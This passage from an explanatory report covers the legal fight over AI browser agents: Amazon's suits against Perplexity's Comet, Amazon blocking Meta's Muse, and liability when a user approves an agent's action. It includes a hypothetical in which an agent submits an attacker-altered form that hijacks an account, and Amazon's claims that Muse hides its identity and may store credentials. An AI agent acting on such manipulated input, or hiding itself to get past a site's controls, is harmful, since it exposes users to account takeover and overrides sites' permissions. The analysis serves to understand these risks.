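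Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, and the users' consent did not protect it. The judge对 treated the user's permission as separate from the site's, and found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

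The ban never took full effect, because the appeals court put it on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). According to a news report reposted by Stockopedia, one judge at the June hearing suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

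On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine, and only the browser contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions. The judges concluded: "It is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

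The ruling didn't settle whether a user's permission can replace the site's. The judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed anything, so they didn't need to decide who could authorise access. They limited the decision to the facts before them, left other kinds of claim open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Those limits matter for remote browsers, which run on the developer's computers and contact the website directly. A court could more easily find that the developer had entered the site's servers, and the earlier Facebook decision would then be a problem for the developer again. An agent in the user's own browser has a stronger defence under this ruling.

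Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Amazon then shifted to an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon proved that those servers had contacted its site directly, the reasoning behind the August ruling would no longer fit the facts.

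Amazon also began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the terms "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Even if Meta is right, Muse still doesn't have Amazon's permission to use its site.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had cut some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has issued a final decision in the case.

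For now, a user's permission may help protect a developer from a hacking claim, but it doesn't require the site to accept the agent. BrightGrid could prohibit agents in its terms, block those it detects and perhaps close the account of a customer who keeps using one. A confirmation prompt can't remove that risk, because it gets permission only from the user.

### Responsibility after the user clicks "yes"

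Suppose an agent asks, "Submit this form on BrightGrid's website?" The user agrees, and the form replaces the account's contact number with an attacker's. The attacker receives the sign-in codes and takes over the account. Payment law doesn't help because there was no bank transfer, and the user and the developer dispute who should bear the loss. Goodwin sees such disputes, between users and the companies whose agents act for them, as the larger unresolved risk.

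The argument for holding the user responsible is that the agent asked and the user consented. Only the user knew which number they wanted, and they could have refused or checked the form. If developers had to pay for every mistake a user approved, they might stop agents from doing useful tasks. The argument is strongest when the confirmation request clearly showed the old and new numbers and the user approved the change without comparing them.

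The case for consent is much weaker here, because the question left out the number. Consent to submitting a form isn't informed consent to giving a stranger the sign-in codes. *Position Paper DFA* (2025), from the Portuguese consumer organisation DECO, makes a similar point about automated contracts, where people "may not have actively consented" and default settings may have misled them.

The developer also designs the question, decides how often the agent asks and can study how people respond. A company that knows many users don't read its prompts can't easily justify treating them as the main safeguard. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Similarly, under American product liability law, a warning on a physical product generally doesn't excuse a dangerous design if the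 maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one. A developer could, for example, have the browser block a change of contact number unless the new number matches the user's request.

A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove that the developer had neglected this duty. A court would need better evidence, such as complaints about confusing screens or tests in which users missed planted mistakes.

The liability rule also affects how often agents ask for approval. If every approval made the user liable for the loss, a developer could protect itself by having the agent ask about everything. In the earlier $200 purchase example, each question would reduce the developer's expected liability by up to $2, even if the user approved without reading and the interruption did more harm than good. If the developer always paid for the loss, users would have less reason to read the requests.

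It would be fairer for the user to bear most of the loss after ignoring an accurate, specific question, and for the developer to bear most of it when the question obscured the important fact, repeated an attacker's story or followed dozens of needless questions. The developer's share would also be larger if ordinary software could have prevented the harm cheaply.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the loss of data that people don't use for work, so a person could claim compensation if a defective agent destroyed their family photographs. It doesn't cover a purely financial loss, such as a payment to the wrong company. A court can reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault, and carelessly approving an action might count as fault.

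Under any of these rules, the outcome may depend on what the user saw. If a log entry records only "approved", nobody can tell from it whether the screen displayed the new number, so the developer would need to keep the exact question the user was shown as well as the answer.
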